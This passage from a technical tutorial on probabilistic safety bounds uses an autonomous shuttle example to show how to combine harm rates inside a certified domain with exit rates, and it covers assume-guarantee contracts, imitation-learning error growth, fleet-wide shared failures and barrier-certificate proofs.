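The full formula gives a probability of harm of about 0.64%. The inside bound alone gives $Tp$, or about 0.01%, which understates the risk by a factor of about 64. If the operator knows nothing about what happens after an exit and counts every exit as harm by setting $r$ to 1, the result is about 63%, which is too high by a factor of about 100. Nearly all of that 63% is the probability of leaving $D$ at least once. The 0.64% figure is below $r$, so it is a valid upper bound even if the true rates are lower than assumed. The simpler formula, $T(p + qr)$, gives 1.01%.

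Almost all of the 0.64% comes from exits, since $qr$ is $10^{-6}$ per hour, a hundred times larger than $p$. Improving each number tenfold in turn shows where effort would pay off:

| Change | Probability of harm by 10,000 hours | Probability of harm per hour in service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638% | $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $p$ ten times lower | 0.633% | $1.00 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $q$ ten times lower | 0.105% | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
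| $r$ ten times lower | 0.070% | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Even a perfect inside bound, $p = 0$, would reduce the total only to 0.632%. Reducing $p$ barely helps until $q$ and $r$ are much smaller. If the operator reduced both of those tenfold, $qr$ would equal $p$, and all three would be worth reducing further.

Lowering $r$ looks better than lowering $q$ in the middle column, partly because operation ends at the first exit. The shuttle's expected service before it exits, causes harm or reaches the end of the horizon is about 6,300 hours with the original $q$ and about 9,500 hours with a $q$ ten times lower. With the lower $q$ it carries passengers for longer, so it has more time to cause harm. Per hour in service, the two improvements are equally good, because the rate of harm is $p + qr$. A real operator would probably put the shuttle back on the road after a harmless exit, and the total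 probability of harm would then keep growing with each further exit.

Even rough evidence about $r$ is valuable. If an operator can show only that at most one exit in ten leads to harm, the bound on the total probability of harm falls from 63% to 6.3%.

The operator can also derive a maximum exit rate. If it accepts a 0.1% probability of harm over 10,000 hours, $T(p + qr)$ must be at most $10^{-3}$. With the same $p$ and $r$, $q$ can be at most $9 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, or one exit in about 111,000 hours, which is about one eleventh of the exit rate of the shuttle in the example.

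### The mistake of conditioning on never leaving

The most serious mistake in combining the bounds is to report the probability of harm given that the system never leaves $D$ during the horizon as if it were the overall probability of harm.

Suppose that a test team runs the shuttle 1,000 times. In 100 runs it skids out of $D$ and crashes. In the other 900 it completes its route without incident. Because the guarantee does not apply outside $D$, the team excludes the 100 crashes and reports no harm in 900 runs. The probability of harm is zero given that the shuttle stays inside $D$, but it is 10% across all runs. Passengers face the 10% risk because they cannot know before boarding whether the shuttle will leave $D$.

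The calculation would be correct if the team kept both of its parts. The shuttle stays inside in 90% of runs, with no harm, and leaves in 10%, always with harm:

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

The team has reported the zero and dropped the rest.

That zero is not a reliable inside bound either, because the mistake can hide harm inside $D$. Suppose that in 20 of the 900 quiet runs the shuttle had instead hit a cyclist on a certified street, and the impact had thrown the shuttle off the street. This harm counts towards $p$ because it happened before the exit, but the team discards these 20 runs with the others because the shuttle left $D$. It then reports no harm in the remaining 880 runs, although the true probability of harm is 12%.

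The inside bound avoids this problem because it requires only that, at the start of each step, the shuttle has stayed inside *so far*. The time of first exit is a *stopping time* under the definition that Chatterjee and colleagues use, because the first $t$ steps are enough to tell whether the shuttle has left by step $t$. A team that selects only the runs in which the shuttle stays inside until $T$ is using information that nobody had when the shuttle set off.

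Ordinary test reports can contain the same mistake less obviously. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of a quantitative safety assessment, in which an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely without intervention from its test driver. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, provided that it operates in the same domain. They warn that this conclusion could stop holding if, for instance, human drivers became more aggressive around such vehicles. If the company counted only miles driven inside the domain, the figure is evidence about $p$ alone. Trips that the test driver cut short when snow began are evidence about $q$, and the company loses that evidence if it deletes them as invalid tests.

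### Guarantees as contracts

Computer scientists have a general theory of guarantees that hold only under stated conditions. An *assume-guarantee contract* for a component consists of an assumption $A$ about its environment and a guarantee $G$ that it must meet when $A$ holds. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, explain that such contracts appeal to car and aircraft manufacturers, which buy whole subsystems from suppliers and often discover design errors only when they put the parts together. With a contract, a supplier can check its part separately.

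For the shuttle, $A$ could be the set of all runs that stay inside $D$, and $G$ the set of all runs without harm. If $M$ is the set of runs that the shuttle can actually produce, the shuttle satisfies the contract when

$$M \cap A \subseteq G, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad M \subseteq G \cup \neg A$$

where $\neg A$ contains every run that breaks the assumption. The second form makes the weakness plain, since a run in which the shuttle leaves $D$ and kills someone satisfies the contract.

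Delahaye and Caillaud add probability by letting some of the environment's inputs, such as the weather, follow a known distribution. A component satisfies a contract *with level* $\beta$ if the contract holds with probability at least $\beta$, whatever values the other inputs take. A manufacturer can then give a supplier the distribution and ask for a component that satisfies the contract in 90% of runs. But runs that break the contract's assumption still count as successes.

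Hampus and Nyberg use a different definition in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*. Their contracts bound the probability that the guarantee holds when the assumption holds, so runs that break the assumption are excluded when assessing the component. The two definitions can give very different impressions of the same shuttle. In the table, every run with an exit ends in a crash, and nine runs in each set of 1,000 end in harm without an exit.

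| Runs with an exit, out of 1,000 | Contract satisfied (Delahaye and Caillaud) | No harm, given no exit (Hampus and Nyberg) | Runs without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 99.0% | 89.1% |
| 900 | 99.1% | 91.0% | 9.1% |

By the first definition, the two shuttles are equally good, even though the second crashes or harms someone in nine out of ten runs. By the second definition, the second shuttle looks worse, but 91% is still far from the true figure. Neither definition is wrong, because a contract describes what a supplier owes under its terms. A passenger's risk also depends on how often those terms apply, so calculating it requires a probability that the assumption holds.

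### Putting a probability on the assumption

In Hampus and Nyberg's example, a main generator must deliver at least one kilowatt throughout the first six hours with probability at least 70%. A backup generator needs the main one to charge it, so its contract assumes that the main generator has delivered a kilowatt for the first three hours. If the main generator later falls short, the backup must cover the next two hours with probability at least 80%. The customer wants a kilowatt from one generator or the other throughout seven hours, with probability above 45%.

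If the main generator lasts six hours, it has already charged the backup, and two more hours of cover are enough to reach seven. The backup's contract requires at least an 80% chance of providing that cover for every possible history of the main generator's output that meets the assumption. The probability of success is therefore at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If the 80% were only an average over all runs in which the backup was charged, its failures could all fall in runs where the main generator lasted six hours, and the guaranteed probability would be 70% minus 20%, or 50%. Both figures meet the customer's requirement, but replacing a bound for every history with an average over a wider set of cases lowers the guarantee by six percentage points. The guarantee from the shuttle's $p$ and $q$ could be weakened in the same way.

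The assumption can also be a statement about probability. In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) include probabilities in both the assumption and the guarantee, instead of attaching a level to the contract as a whole. For the shuttle, the assumption might be that the probability of leaving the domain in the next hour is at most $10^{-4}$. A single exit would be compatible with this assumption, but would violate an assumption that the shuttle never leaves the domain.

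*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives rules under which another component must establish the assumption. In its introductory example, the probability that a sender's message collides with another is below 0.1. If this holds, the channel guarantees that it will broadcast the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets that bound, the receiver guarantees that the message will arrive with probability at least 0.7. Together, the three statements prove that the system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7.

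The shuttle's bounds fit this pattern. The team that dispatches the shuttle could show that it leaves $D$ within 10,000 hours with probability at most 0.64. The makers of the driving system could show that, if that bound holds, the probability of harm is at most 0.0065, which is the sum of 0.0001 for harm inside $D$ and 0.64 × 0.01 for harm after an exit. Each party proves something within its control, and the final bound does not assume that the shuttle stays inside $D$.

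Combining contracts can require independence, even though the split at first exit does not. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts with levels $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the combination satisfies the joint contract with level $\beta_1\beta_2$. Their proof requires the components to have separate random inputs with independent distributions. The shuttle's brakes and cameras are exposed to the same weather, so the rule does not apply to them directly. The operator can add the failure probabilities instead, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* does for the layers of a language-model agent. For two components at 90%, this guarantees 80%, which is only slightly lower than the 81% under independence and avoids an assumption that is probably false.

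### When the assumption fails

When the assumption of a classical contract fails, the component's supplier has not broken the contract, but anyone relying on the component has no bound unless they have obtained a separate one for this case. For the shuttle, that separate bound is $r$.

Delahaye and Caillaud describe how to repair a contract after finding that its assumption was too optimistic. A system has three possible sources of failure, and its designers assume that the third never occurs. Two suppliers deliver components with levels $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the whole system satisfies its contract with level $\alpha\beta$. When the designers learn that the third failure can occur, they replace the contract with one that has no assumption and multiply the old level by $\gamma$, the probability that the system behaves properly given that the old contract holds. They don't have to divide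 the work among the suppliers again.

In the first row of the table, 991 of the 1,000 runs satisfy the old contract, so the old level is 0.991. Of those 991 runs, 891 are free of harm, so $\gamma$ is about 0.899 and the product is 0.891, the true share of runs without harm. The old contract doesn't help find $\gamma$, because the other 100 runs also satisfy it, even though the shuttle left $D$ and crashed. To calculate $\gamma$, the operator needs to know how often the shuttle leaves $D$ and how often harm follows, which $q$ and $r$ provide.

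The later article *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) covers both reliability, which concerns whether a whole run goes well, and availability, which concerns the share of time during which things are in order. An availability figure for the domain, such as "inside $D$ for 99.99% of operating hours", does not determine $q$. A shuttle that spends one hour in 10,000 outside $D$ may have left once for an hour or sixty times for a minute each. If each exit carries the same small risk of harm, sixty exits carry about sixty times the risk of one.

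*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture* proposes *robust contracts*, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee at most in proportion to the violation, instead of cancelling it. This requires measuring how far the system has departed from the assumption, which is straightforward for speeds and times but not for the meaning of a plan written in words.

The bound $T(p + qr)$ already behaves like a robust contract with respect to the exit rate. If the true rate exceeds $q$ by $\delta$, the bound rises by $Tr\delta$. For the shuttle, an exit rate ten times higher than expected would raise the bound from about 1% to about 10%, which is much worse but still limits the probability of harm. Errors in $r$ have a similar effect. Leaving $D$ is harder to handle, because the paper treats an exit from the operational design domain as a violation that a robust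 contract may be unable to tolerate, and therefore still requires a monitor to detect it.

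## What happens to the combined bound over long horizons?

The 0.64% probability of harm calculated for the shuttle covers 10,000 hours. If the shuttle keeps running beyond that and its exit rate stays the same, it will almost certainly leave its certified domain, $D$, eventually.

Suppose the shuttle leaves with probability exactly $q$ in each hour it spends inside. Ignoring harm, the probability that it is still inside after $T$ hours is $(1-q)^T$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, and the mean time to the first exit is $1/q$. With $q = 10^{-4}$ per hour, the mean is 10,000 hours. About 37% of such shuttles are still inside after 10,000 hours, and about one in 22,000 is after 100,000 hours.

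A long mean time to exit promises less than it seems to. About one of these shuttles in a hundred leaves within its first 100 hours, or eight days at twelve hours a day. To keep the probability of any exit below $\delta$ over the whole horizon, the operator needs

$$q \le 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/T} \approx \frac{\delta}{T}$$

To keep the chance of exit over 10,000 hours at or below 1%, $q$ can be at most about $10^{-6}$ per hour, or one exit per million hours on average. Keeping the same limit over a horizon ten times longer requires an exit rate ten times lower.

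The shuttle is certain to leave the certified domain eventually if the true exit rate stays above some positive number. But proving only that the rate is *at most* $10^{-4}$ does not show that the shuttle will ever leave.

### A world model that is wrong once in a million steps

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to errors in a world model. Suppose that a verifier has proved that a system meets its safety specification for $n$ steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

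$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a million steps, this is about 37%. If the shuttle's model takes ten steps per second, a million steps is less than 28 hours of driving. A guarantee of 99% over the same period needs an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-8}$.

The true probability of staying safe could be much higher than 37%, because a wrong prediction often does no damage. The formula counts every model error as a violation, much as setting $r = 1$ counts every exit as harm. It also holds only if $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If $\varepsilon$ limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors at different steps may all fall in different runs. The guarantee is then $1 - n\varepsilon$, which is zero for these figures.

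A constant $\varepsilon$ may be optimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the inputs a system receives are likely to shift over time, which makes it hard to base long-term guarantees on tests, and that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. A shuttle's town will change over ten years as the council rebuilds junctions and people take up new kinds of scooter, so an exit rate that was correct in the first year may be too low by the fifth.

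### When the horizon can be unlimited

A useful guarantee for an unlimited horizon needs an exit rate that is zero or that falls fast enough.

The rate is zero if no disturbance that can occur is able to push the system out. Suppose that at every step the shuttle's steering removes half of its sideways offset from the centre of the lane, while wind and the slope of the road push it by at most 10 cm. If the offset is at most 20 cm now, it will be at most 10 + 10 = 20 cm at the next step, and so on for ever. Control engineers call such a region *robustly invariant*. In symbols, if $f(x, w)$ is the next state after state $x$ and disturbance $w$, and $W$ is the set of possible disturbances, then

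$$f(x, w) \in D \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } w \in W$$

The proof depends on the 10 cm limit. If the wind can push the shuttle by 15 cm, the smallest invariant range is 30 cm on either side, which no longer fits in a domain that allows only 20 cm. If the pushes follow a Gaussian distribution, which puts no limit on their size, the shuttle will eventually leave any such range. Invariance can also cover only the conditions that the vehicle controls, so it cannot cover snowfall.

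The yearly chance of leaving the domain may instead fall over time. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a shuttle leaves in year $t$ if it has not left before. The probability of ever leaving is at most $q_1 + q_2 + \dots$, so it is small if this sum is small. A shuttle with a 1% chance of leaving in its first year, and half the previous year's chance in each later year, leaves with probability at most 2% however long it runs. If the chance instead falls as 1%, 1/2%, 1/3% and so on, the sum grows without limit and the shuttle is certain to leave eventually. But it would take about $10^{30}$ years to reach even odds of having left, so this certainty doesn't matter to its operator in practice.

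Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, give a method for proving that the risk falls. It applies to stochastic differential equations, which describe continuous motion under constant random pushes. The analyst names an unsafe region, which could be everything outside $D$, and a computer searches for a barrier certificate $V$, here a non-negative function of the state whose expected value shrinks at an exponential rate $\Lambda$. If $V$ is at least $l$ throughout the unsafe region, then

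$$\Pr(\text{unsafe at some time after } T) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(X_0)]}{l}\, e^{-\Lambda T}$$

where $X_0$ is the starting state. The analyst chooses a $T$ large enough to make this tail negligible, bounds the risk before $T$ by a method for finite horizons, and adds the two.

In one example, the risk is at most 0.1961 during the first six units of time and at most $3.80\,e^{-9}$, or about 0.0005, after that. The risk over unlimited time is therefore at most 0.1966. An older method that uses a single certificate for all time gives a bound of 0.2654.

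The random pushes in this example never fade. The tail shrinks because Feng and colleagues stop the process when it reaches the edge of the region they model, and that edge includes a circle around the system's resting point. In their example of an animal population, the random pushes are proportional to the population's size and fade with it. Such a bound could hold for a single shuttle trip because the trip ends at the depot, but not for a shuttle that goes out every morning into the same climate, since no tail bound can shrink to zero when exit is certain.

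### Systems that last long but not for ever

Physicists call a system *metastable* if it stays near one pattern of behaviour for a very long time but is sure to leave it eventually. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) applies the idea to walking robots, where leaving the pattern means falling.

Byl and Tedrake's simplest model is a rimless wheel, a hub with eight spokes that rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it rolls forever. They make the ground uneven by drawing each step's slope at random, with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. They divide the wheel's speed into 250 values, add a state for "fallen", and compute a matrix of the probabilities of moving between states in one step.

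The eigenvalues of this matrix describe how quickly the wheel forgets and how quickly it fails. The largest is 1 and belongs to the fallen state, which the wheel never leaves. The third largest is about 0.5, which means that roughly half of the influence of the starting speed disappears with every step. After a few steps, the speeds of the wheels that are still rolling follow a fixed pattern, called the *quasi-stationary distribution*:

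$$\phi_i = \lim_{n \to \infty} \Pr(\text{state } i \text{ at step } n \mid \text{not fallen by step } n)$$

From then on, a wheel that is still rolling falls with the same probability at every step, $1 - \lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue. Here $\lambda_2$ is 0.999998446, so the probability is about $1.55 \times 10^{-6}$ per step and a wheel lasts about 643,600 steps on average. A metastable system therefore has a constant exit rate $q = 1 - \lambda_2$ once it has settled, so the calculations for constant rates apply to it too. About 1% of the wheels fall within the first 6,500 steps.

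Byl and Tedrake cut off the random slopes at 10 degrees either side of the mean, so the disturbances are bounded. The wheel still eventually falls, because by their equations a single level step is enough to stop a wheel rolling at its steady speed. Most falls are sudden, starting from ordinary speeds and seldom from a wheel that has already slowed almost to a halt. If a shuttle's exits from $D$ are as sudden, its distance from the boundary will give little warning.

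In this model, the slope at each step is independent of earlier slopes, whereas snow comes in spells. A shuttle's exit rate also differs between January and July, so an engineer who wanted a quasi-stationary distribution for the shuttle would have to include the weather and season in the state.

### Returning to the domain

The formula for a single exit no longer applies if the shuttle returns to service after an exit, because it can then leave $D$ again. For example, heavy snow might stop it for an afternoon before it resumes the next morning. The expected number of exits in $T$ hours is at most $qT$, and each leads to harm with probability at most $r$. Adding the risk of harm inside $D$ gives $T(p + qr)$ again, or about 1% for the shuttle over 10,000 hours.

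The table uses the shuttle's figures ($p = 10^{-8}$ and $q = 10^{-4}$ per hour, $r = 10^{-2}$) as the true rates and leaves out time spent outside the certified domain.

| Horizon (hours) | At least one exit | Harm, if service ends at the first exit | Harm, if the shuttle returns after each harmless exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.64% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
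| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1.0% | 64% |

Retiring the shuttle at its first exit caps the probability of harm at about 1%, because the shuttle risks harm outside the domain only once. If it can return and keep operating, there is no such cap. In the last row, $T(p + qr)$ is 101%, so the simple bound is no longer informative.

For a shuttle that returns, $r$ must be the probability of harm between the exit and the return. Harm after the return counts toward $p$ or toward the next exit. But the operator established $p$ and $q$ for shuttles that had never left $D$, and must show that both still hold after the excursion before reusing them.

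Returning to a certified street in clear weather does not by itself show that the guarantee applies again. Ice on a camera, wet brakes or an error in the estimated position can outlast the snow that caused them, and all of them affect what the shuttle does next. The effect of past disturbances on the wheel halves with each step, but a scratched lens stays scratched until someone repairs or replaces it. The operator therefore has to inspect or test whatever the excursion could have changed, including anything the software has stored about the shuttle's surroundings.

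Whether the bounds can stay as they are also depends on what caused the exit. They can if the cause was a listed condition, such as snow, that has been forcing the shuttle out about as often as expected. If the cause was missing from the world model, the exit is evidence that $q$ was wrong, and someone has to correct the model or narrow $D$ before the shuttle goes back.

A shuttle that sets off as soon as snowfall drops to the permitted limit may leave its certified domain again within minutes, so its exit rate in that hour is far above $10^{-4}$. The operator could require snowfall to stay well below the limit for an hour before the shuttle sets off. This reduces service somewhat but avoids a string of short excursions, each with its own risk.

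### Early mistakes in imitation learning

The bound grows in proportion to $T$ only if $r$ stays constant as the horizon lengthens. Suppose the shuttle doesn't notice when it leaves the domain and keeps driving, with a probability $s$ of causing harm in each hour outside. An early exit then exposes passengers for most of the horizon, and exits add about $qsT^2/2$ to the probability of harm. With $q = 10^{-4}$ and $s = 10^{-6}$, this is 0.005% over 1,000 hours and 0.02% over 2,000, so doubling the horizon quadruples this added risk.

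The same quadratic growth appears in *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose the program errs with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert meets. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$. One error can take the program to a situation the expert never entered, where it has no example to follow and may err at every remaining step.

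For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 mistakes, 100 times the $T\varepsilon = 0.1$ expected if one error did not lead to others. A program reaches the bound if all the errors counted in $\varepsilon$ occur at the first step. Because $\varepsilon$ is an average over 100 steps, the error rate at the first step can be 10%, and each of those errors leads to mistakes at all 100 steps. The situations in the expert's recordings correspond to $D$ here, and the program leaves $D$ at its first error.

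Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program first learns from the expert's runs. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. The program retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Because the data comes to include situations that result from the program's own errors, DAgger in effect enlarges $D$ to cover the situations the program actually reaches.

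With $\varepsilon$ measured in those places, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the expert can't recover, as when a shuttle has driven into a river, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger also needs a setting where an imperfect program can make errors. Ross and colleagues used two video games, but a shuttle would need a simulator or a safety driver.

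The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still warns that low imitation error does not guarantee a robot's success in operation unless the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet.

### What newer theory adds

Quadratic growth is avoidable in some settings, and in others the growth can be far worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues for programs that learn from recordings alone. If the program can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and the total reward for a run has a fixed limit, the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the horizon. The training has to use a loss that adds up over each complete run. Training this way limits the probability that a whole run differs from the expert's, which resembles a direct bound on the chance of ever leaving $D$.

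Many programs cannot represent the expert exactly. For example, a shuttle's cameras may see less than the human driver it copies. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a strong dependence on the horizon in its experiments. It compares them with earlier experiments that had no mismatch between program and expert, and suggests that the mismatch may matter more than a shortage of data. If so, recording more hours of human driving would not remove the dependence on the horizon.

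Experts also make mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert whose action at each step is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$, while the program tries to match what the expert would do without the noise. If the program learns only from recordings, the number of runs it needs grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, because a run of $T$ steps is free of noise with probability $(1-\eta)^T$, as in the formula for a faulty world model. At 1% noise and 1,000 steps, only about one run in 23,000 is clean. If the program can instead consult the noisy expert in the situations it reaches, as in DAgger, the number of runs grows only as a power of the horizon.

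A program can copy a chess move exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off, so its safety depends on whether small errors grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the effects of any disturbance die away quickly and the expert is smooth and consistent. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that look identical in the recordings. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a program that copies the recordings closely will destabilise one of the two. In the paper's simulation of such a system, every learned policy did worse in the long run than applying no control.

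The theorem applies to programs that choose each action as a smooth function of the current state, possibly with some fixed noise. It does not cover other designs, or recordings in which the expert visits a wide enough spread of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both as remedies. In action chunking, the program chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again.

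*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much executing actions in chunks can help when the dynamics are smooth and free of randomness. Over $T$ steps, the error of a program that acts on the current state can grow like $2^T$. With chunks of $k$ actions, the growth is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For 20 steps and chunks of 10, the first expression is about a million and the second is 121.

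A program gets the same reduction if it chooses one action at a time from an observation $k$ steps old, because older observations have had less time to drift from the expert's. On a set of 90 simulated robot tasks, the success rate was 69% for programs that acted on the current observation, 89% with chunks and 94% with delayed observations. But in a task that involved hanging up a tool, the success rate was 52% with delayed observations and 75% with chunks.

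Neither method transfers easily to a street, because a shuttle that acts on an old observation, or finishes a sequence of actions before looking again, will react late to a pedestrian. Either method might reduce the drift out of $D$ but raise the inside bound $p$.

### Fleets and shared causes

A shuttle running twelve hours a day would need more than two centuries to accumulate a million hours. A fleet of 100 does so in 10,000 hours per vehicle. If each shuttle leaves $D$ with probability $10^{-4}$ per hour, the fleet averages one exit every 100 hours, whether or not the exits are independent.

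The timing of these exits, however, depends heavily on whether they share a cause. If the shuttles leave the domain independently, the probability that ten or more do so in a given hour is about $2 \times 10^{-27}$. If the only cause is heavy snow that reaches the whole town at once, each shuttle has the same $q$ as before, but all 100 leave together, on average once in 10,000 hours.

The expected amount of harm is also the same if $r$ is the same, but a shared exit makes it more likely that many harmful incidents happen at once. With $r = 10^{-2}$, a snowfall that stops all 100 shuttles has about a 0.3% chance of leading to five or more harmful incidents, assuming that what happens to one stopped shuttle does not affect the others. With independent exits, five incidents in the same hour would practically never happen.

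In practice, $r$ would probably rise if the whole fleet stopped at once. A remote team that can help three stopped shuttles an hour would leave most of 100 waiting, and the stopped vehicles may block ambulances or one another. If $r$ rises from 1% to 5% in a mass exit, the expected harm from exits is five times higher, even though no shuttle exits more often. The operator therefore needs separate values of $r$ for mass exits and single-shuttle exits.

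Snow affects one town at a time, but shuttles in different towns may run the same software with the same map format and world model, so a faulty update could take all of them outside $D$ within minutes. An average exit rate would not distinguish such a fleet from one whose vehicles fail separately. The risk norm proposed by Gyllenhammar and colleagues sets a maximum frequency for each type of loss. It could distinguish the two fleets if the operator added a type such as ten or more shuttles stopped in traffic at once.

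## How can the probability of leaving the domain be bounded by proof?

So far the exit bound has been a number that somebody supplies. An engineer with a model of how the system moves from one step to the next can derive it by finding a *barrier certificate*, a function that gives every state a score. The score is low where an exit is unlikely and high near the edge of the certified domain, $D$. If it can grow only slowly on average while the system is inside $D$, the system is unlikely to leave soon. Each condition in the proof concerns a single step, so the engineer doesn't have to simulate whole trips or list the ways the system might leave.

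### Supermartingales

The proof uses an idea from gambling. A *supermartingale* is a sequence of random values $M_0, M_1, M_2, \dots$ whose next value is on average no higher than the current one, whatever has happened before:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid M_0, \dots, M_t] \le M_t$$

A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every game in the casino is fair or favours the house. If she arrives with £10, cannot borrow, and goes home as soon as she has £1,000, her chance of reaching £1,000 is at most 1%, whatever strategy she uses. If it were 2%, her average final sum would be at least 2% of £1,000, or £20, which is more than she brought.

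In general, a supermartingale that starts at $v$ and never goes below zero reaches 1 with probability at most $v$. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. To apply it to the shuttle, an engineer replaces the gambler's money with a nonnegative score $V(x)$ for each state $x$, scaled so that every state outside $D$ scores at least 1. If the score never rises on average while the shuttle is inside $D$, the probability that the shuttle ever leaves is at most its starting score.

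This gives no useful bound for a shuttle under Gaussian pushes, because the shuttle is certain to leave any limited range eventually. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that no certificate can then prove that the probability of ever leaving is below 1.

### The certificate for a finite horizon

For a limited number of steps, the score may rise a little. A function $V$ is a finite-horizon certificate if, for some constant $c \ge 0$,

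$$
\begin{aligned}
V(x) &\ge 0 && \text{for every state } x\\
V(x) &\ge 1 && \text{for every } x \notin D\\
\mathbb{E}[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] &\le V(x) + c && \text{for every } x \in D
\end{aligned}
$$

where $X_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. The probability of leaving $D$ within $T$ steps, starting from $x_0$, is then at most

$$V(x_0) + cT$$

To prove this, let $\tau$ be the time when the system first leaves $D$. The *stopped process* follows the real system until $\tau$ and then stays forever in the first state outside $D$. Let $M_t$ be its score after $t$ steps. Before the exit, $M_t$ rises by at most $c$ per step on average, and afterwards it doesn't change. Its average after $T$ steps is therefore at most $V(x_0) + cT$.

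If the shuttle has left by time $T$, its frozen score is at least 1, and if it has not, its score is at least 0. The average score is therefore at least the probability that it has left:

$$\Pr(\tau \le T) \le \mathbb{E}[M_T] \le V(x_0) + cT$$

Without the freezing, a shuttle could slide off a certified street, return before time $T$, and end with a low score, so the proof would not account for its exit.

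This bound covers the whole horizon, so an operator can multiply it by $r$ and add the result to the probability of harm before exit. It also removes the need for a per-step bound $q$ that holds for every history. A state from which the shuttle is likely to leave in the next step gets a score close to 1, but this raises the bound only slightly if the shuttle rarely reaches that state.

### A certificate for keeping to the lane

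In the earlier steering example, the steering halves the shuttle's sideways offset at each step, and $D$ allows an offset of up to 20 cm. Suppose the random pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the current offset is $x$ and the push is $w$, the next offset is $x/2 + w$.

The simplest candidate is $V(x) = (x/20)^2$. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 outside the permitted range. Its expected value after one step is

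$$\frac{x^2/4 + 2^2}{400} = \frac{V(x)}{4} + 0.01$$

so it rises by at most 0.01 per step. Higher powers of $x/20$ also qualify, with a smaller $c$. For a shuttle that starts in the centre of the lane, where $V$ is zero, they give these bounds:

| Certificate | $c$ | Exit within 100 steps | Exit within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x/20)^2$ | 0.01 | 100% | no information |
| $(x/20)^4$ | 0.00036 | 3.6% | 36% |
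| $(x/20)^6$ | 0.000034 | 0.34% | 3.4% |

The higher powers give tighter bounds because they are almost flat in the middle of the lane, where the shuttle spends nearly all its time, and rise steeply only near the edge. All three bounds are still far above the true probability of an exit within 1,000 steps, which is below $10^{-14}$. The offset settles to a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm, so 20 cm is more than eight standard deviations away. This probability is easy to calculate directly because the steering is linear and the pushes are Gaussian. Certificates are meant for systems where no such calculation is available.

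### From Kushner to Santoyo

Harold Kushner developed the theory in the 1960s, and later papers usually cite his 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas applied the idea to safety verification in 2004 and 2007, using computers to search for the function. They wanted bounds for unlimited time, so they required a true supermartingale, with $c = 0$. In 2012 Steinhardt and Tedrake allowed a constant rise $c$, which limited the bound to a finite horizon, and called the resulting function a *c-martingale*.

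Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, went back to a more flexible condition of Kushner's, in which the permitted rise depends on the state:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x] \le \frac{V(x)}{\alpha} + \beta \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

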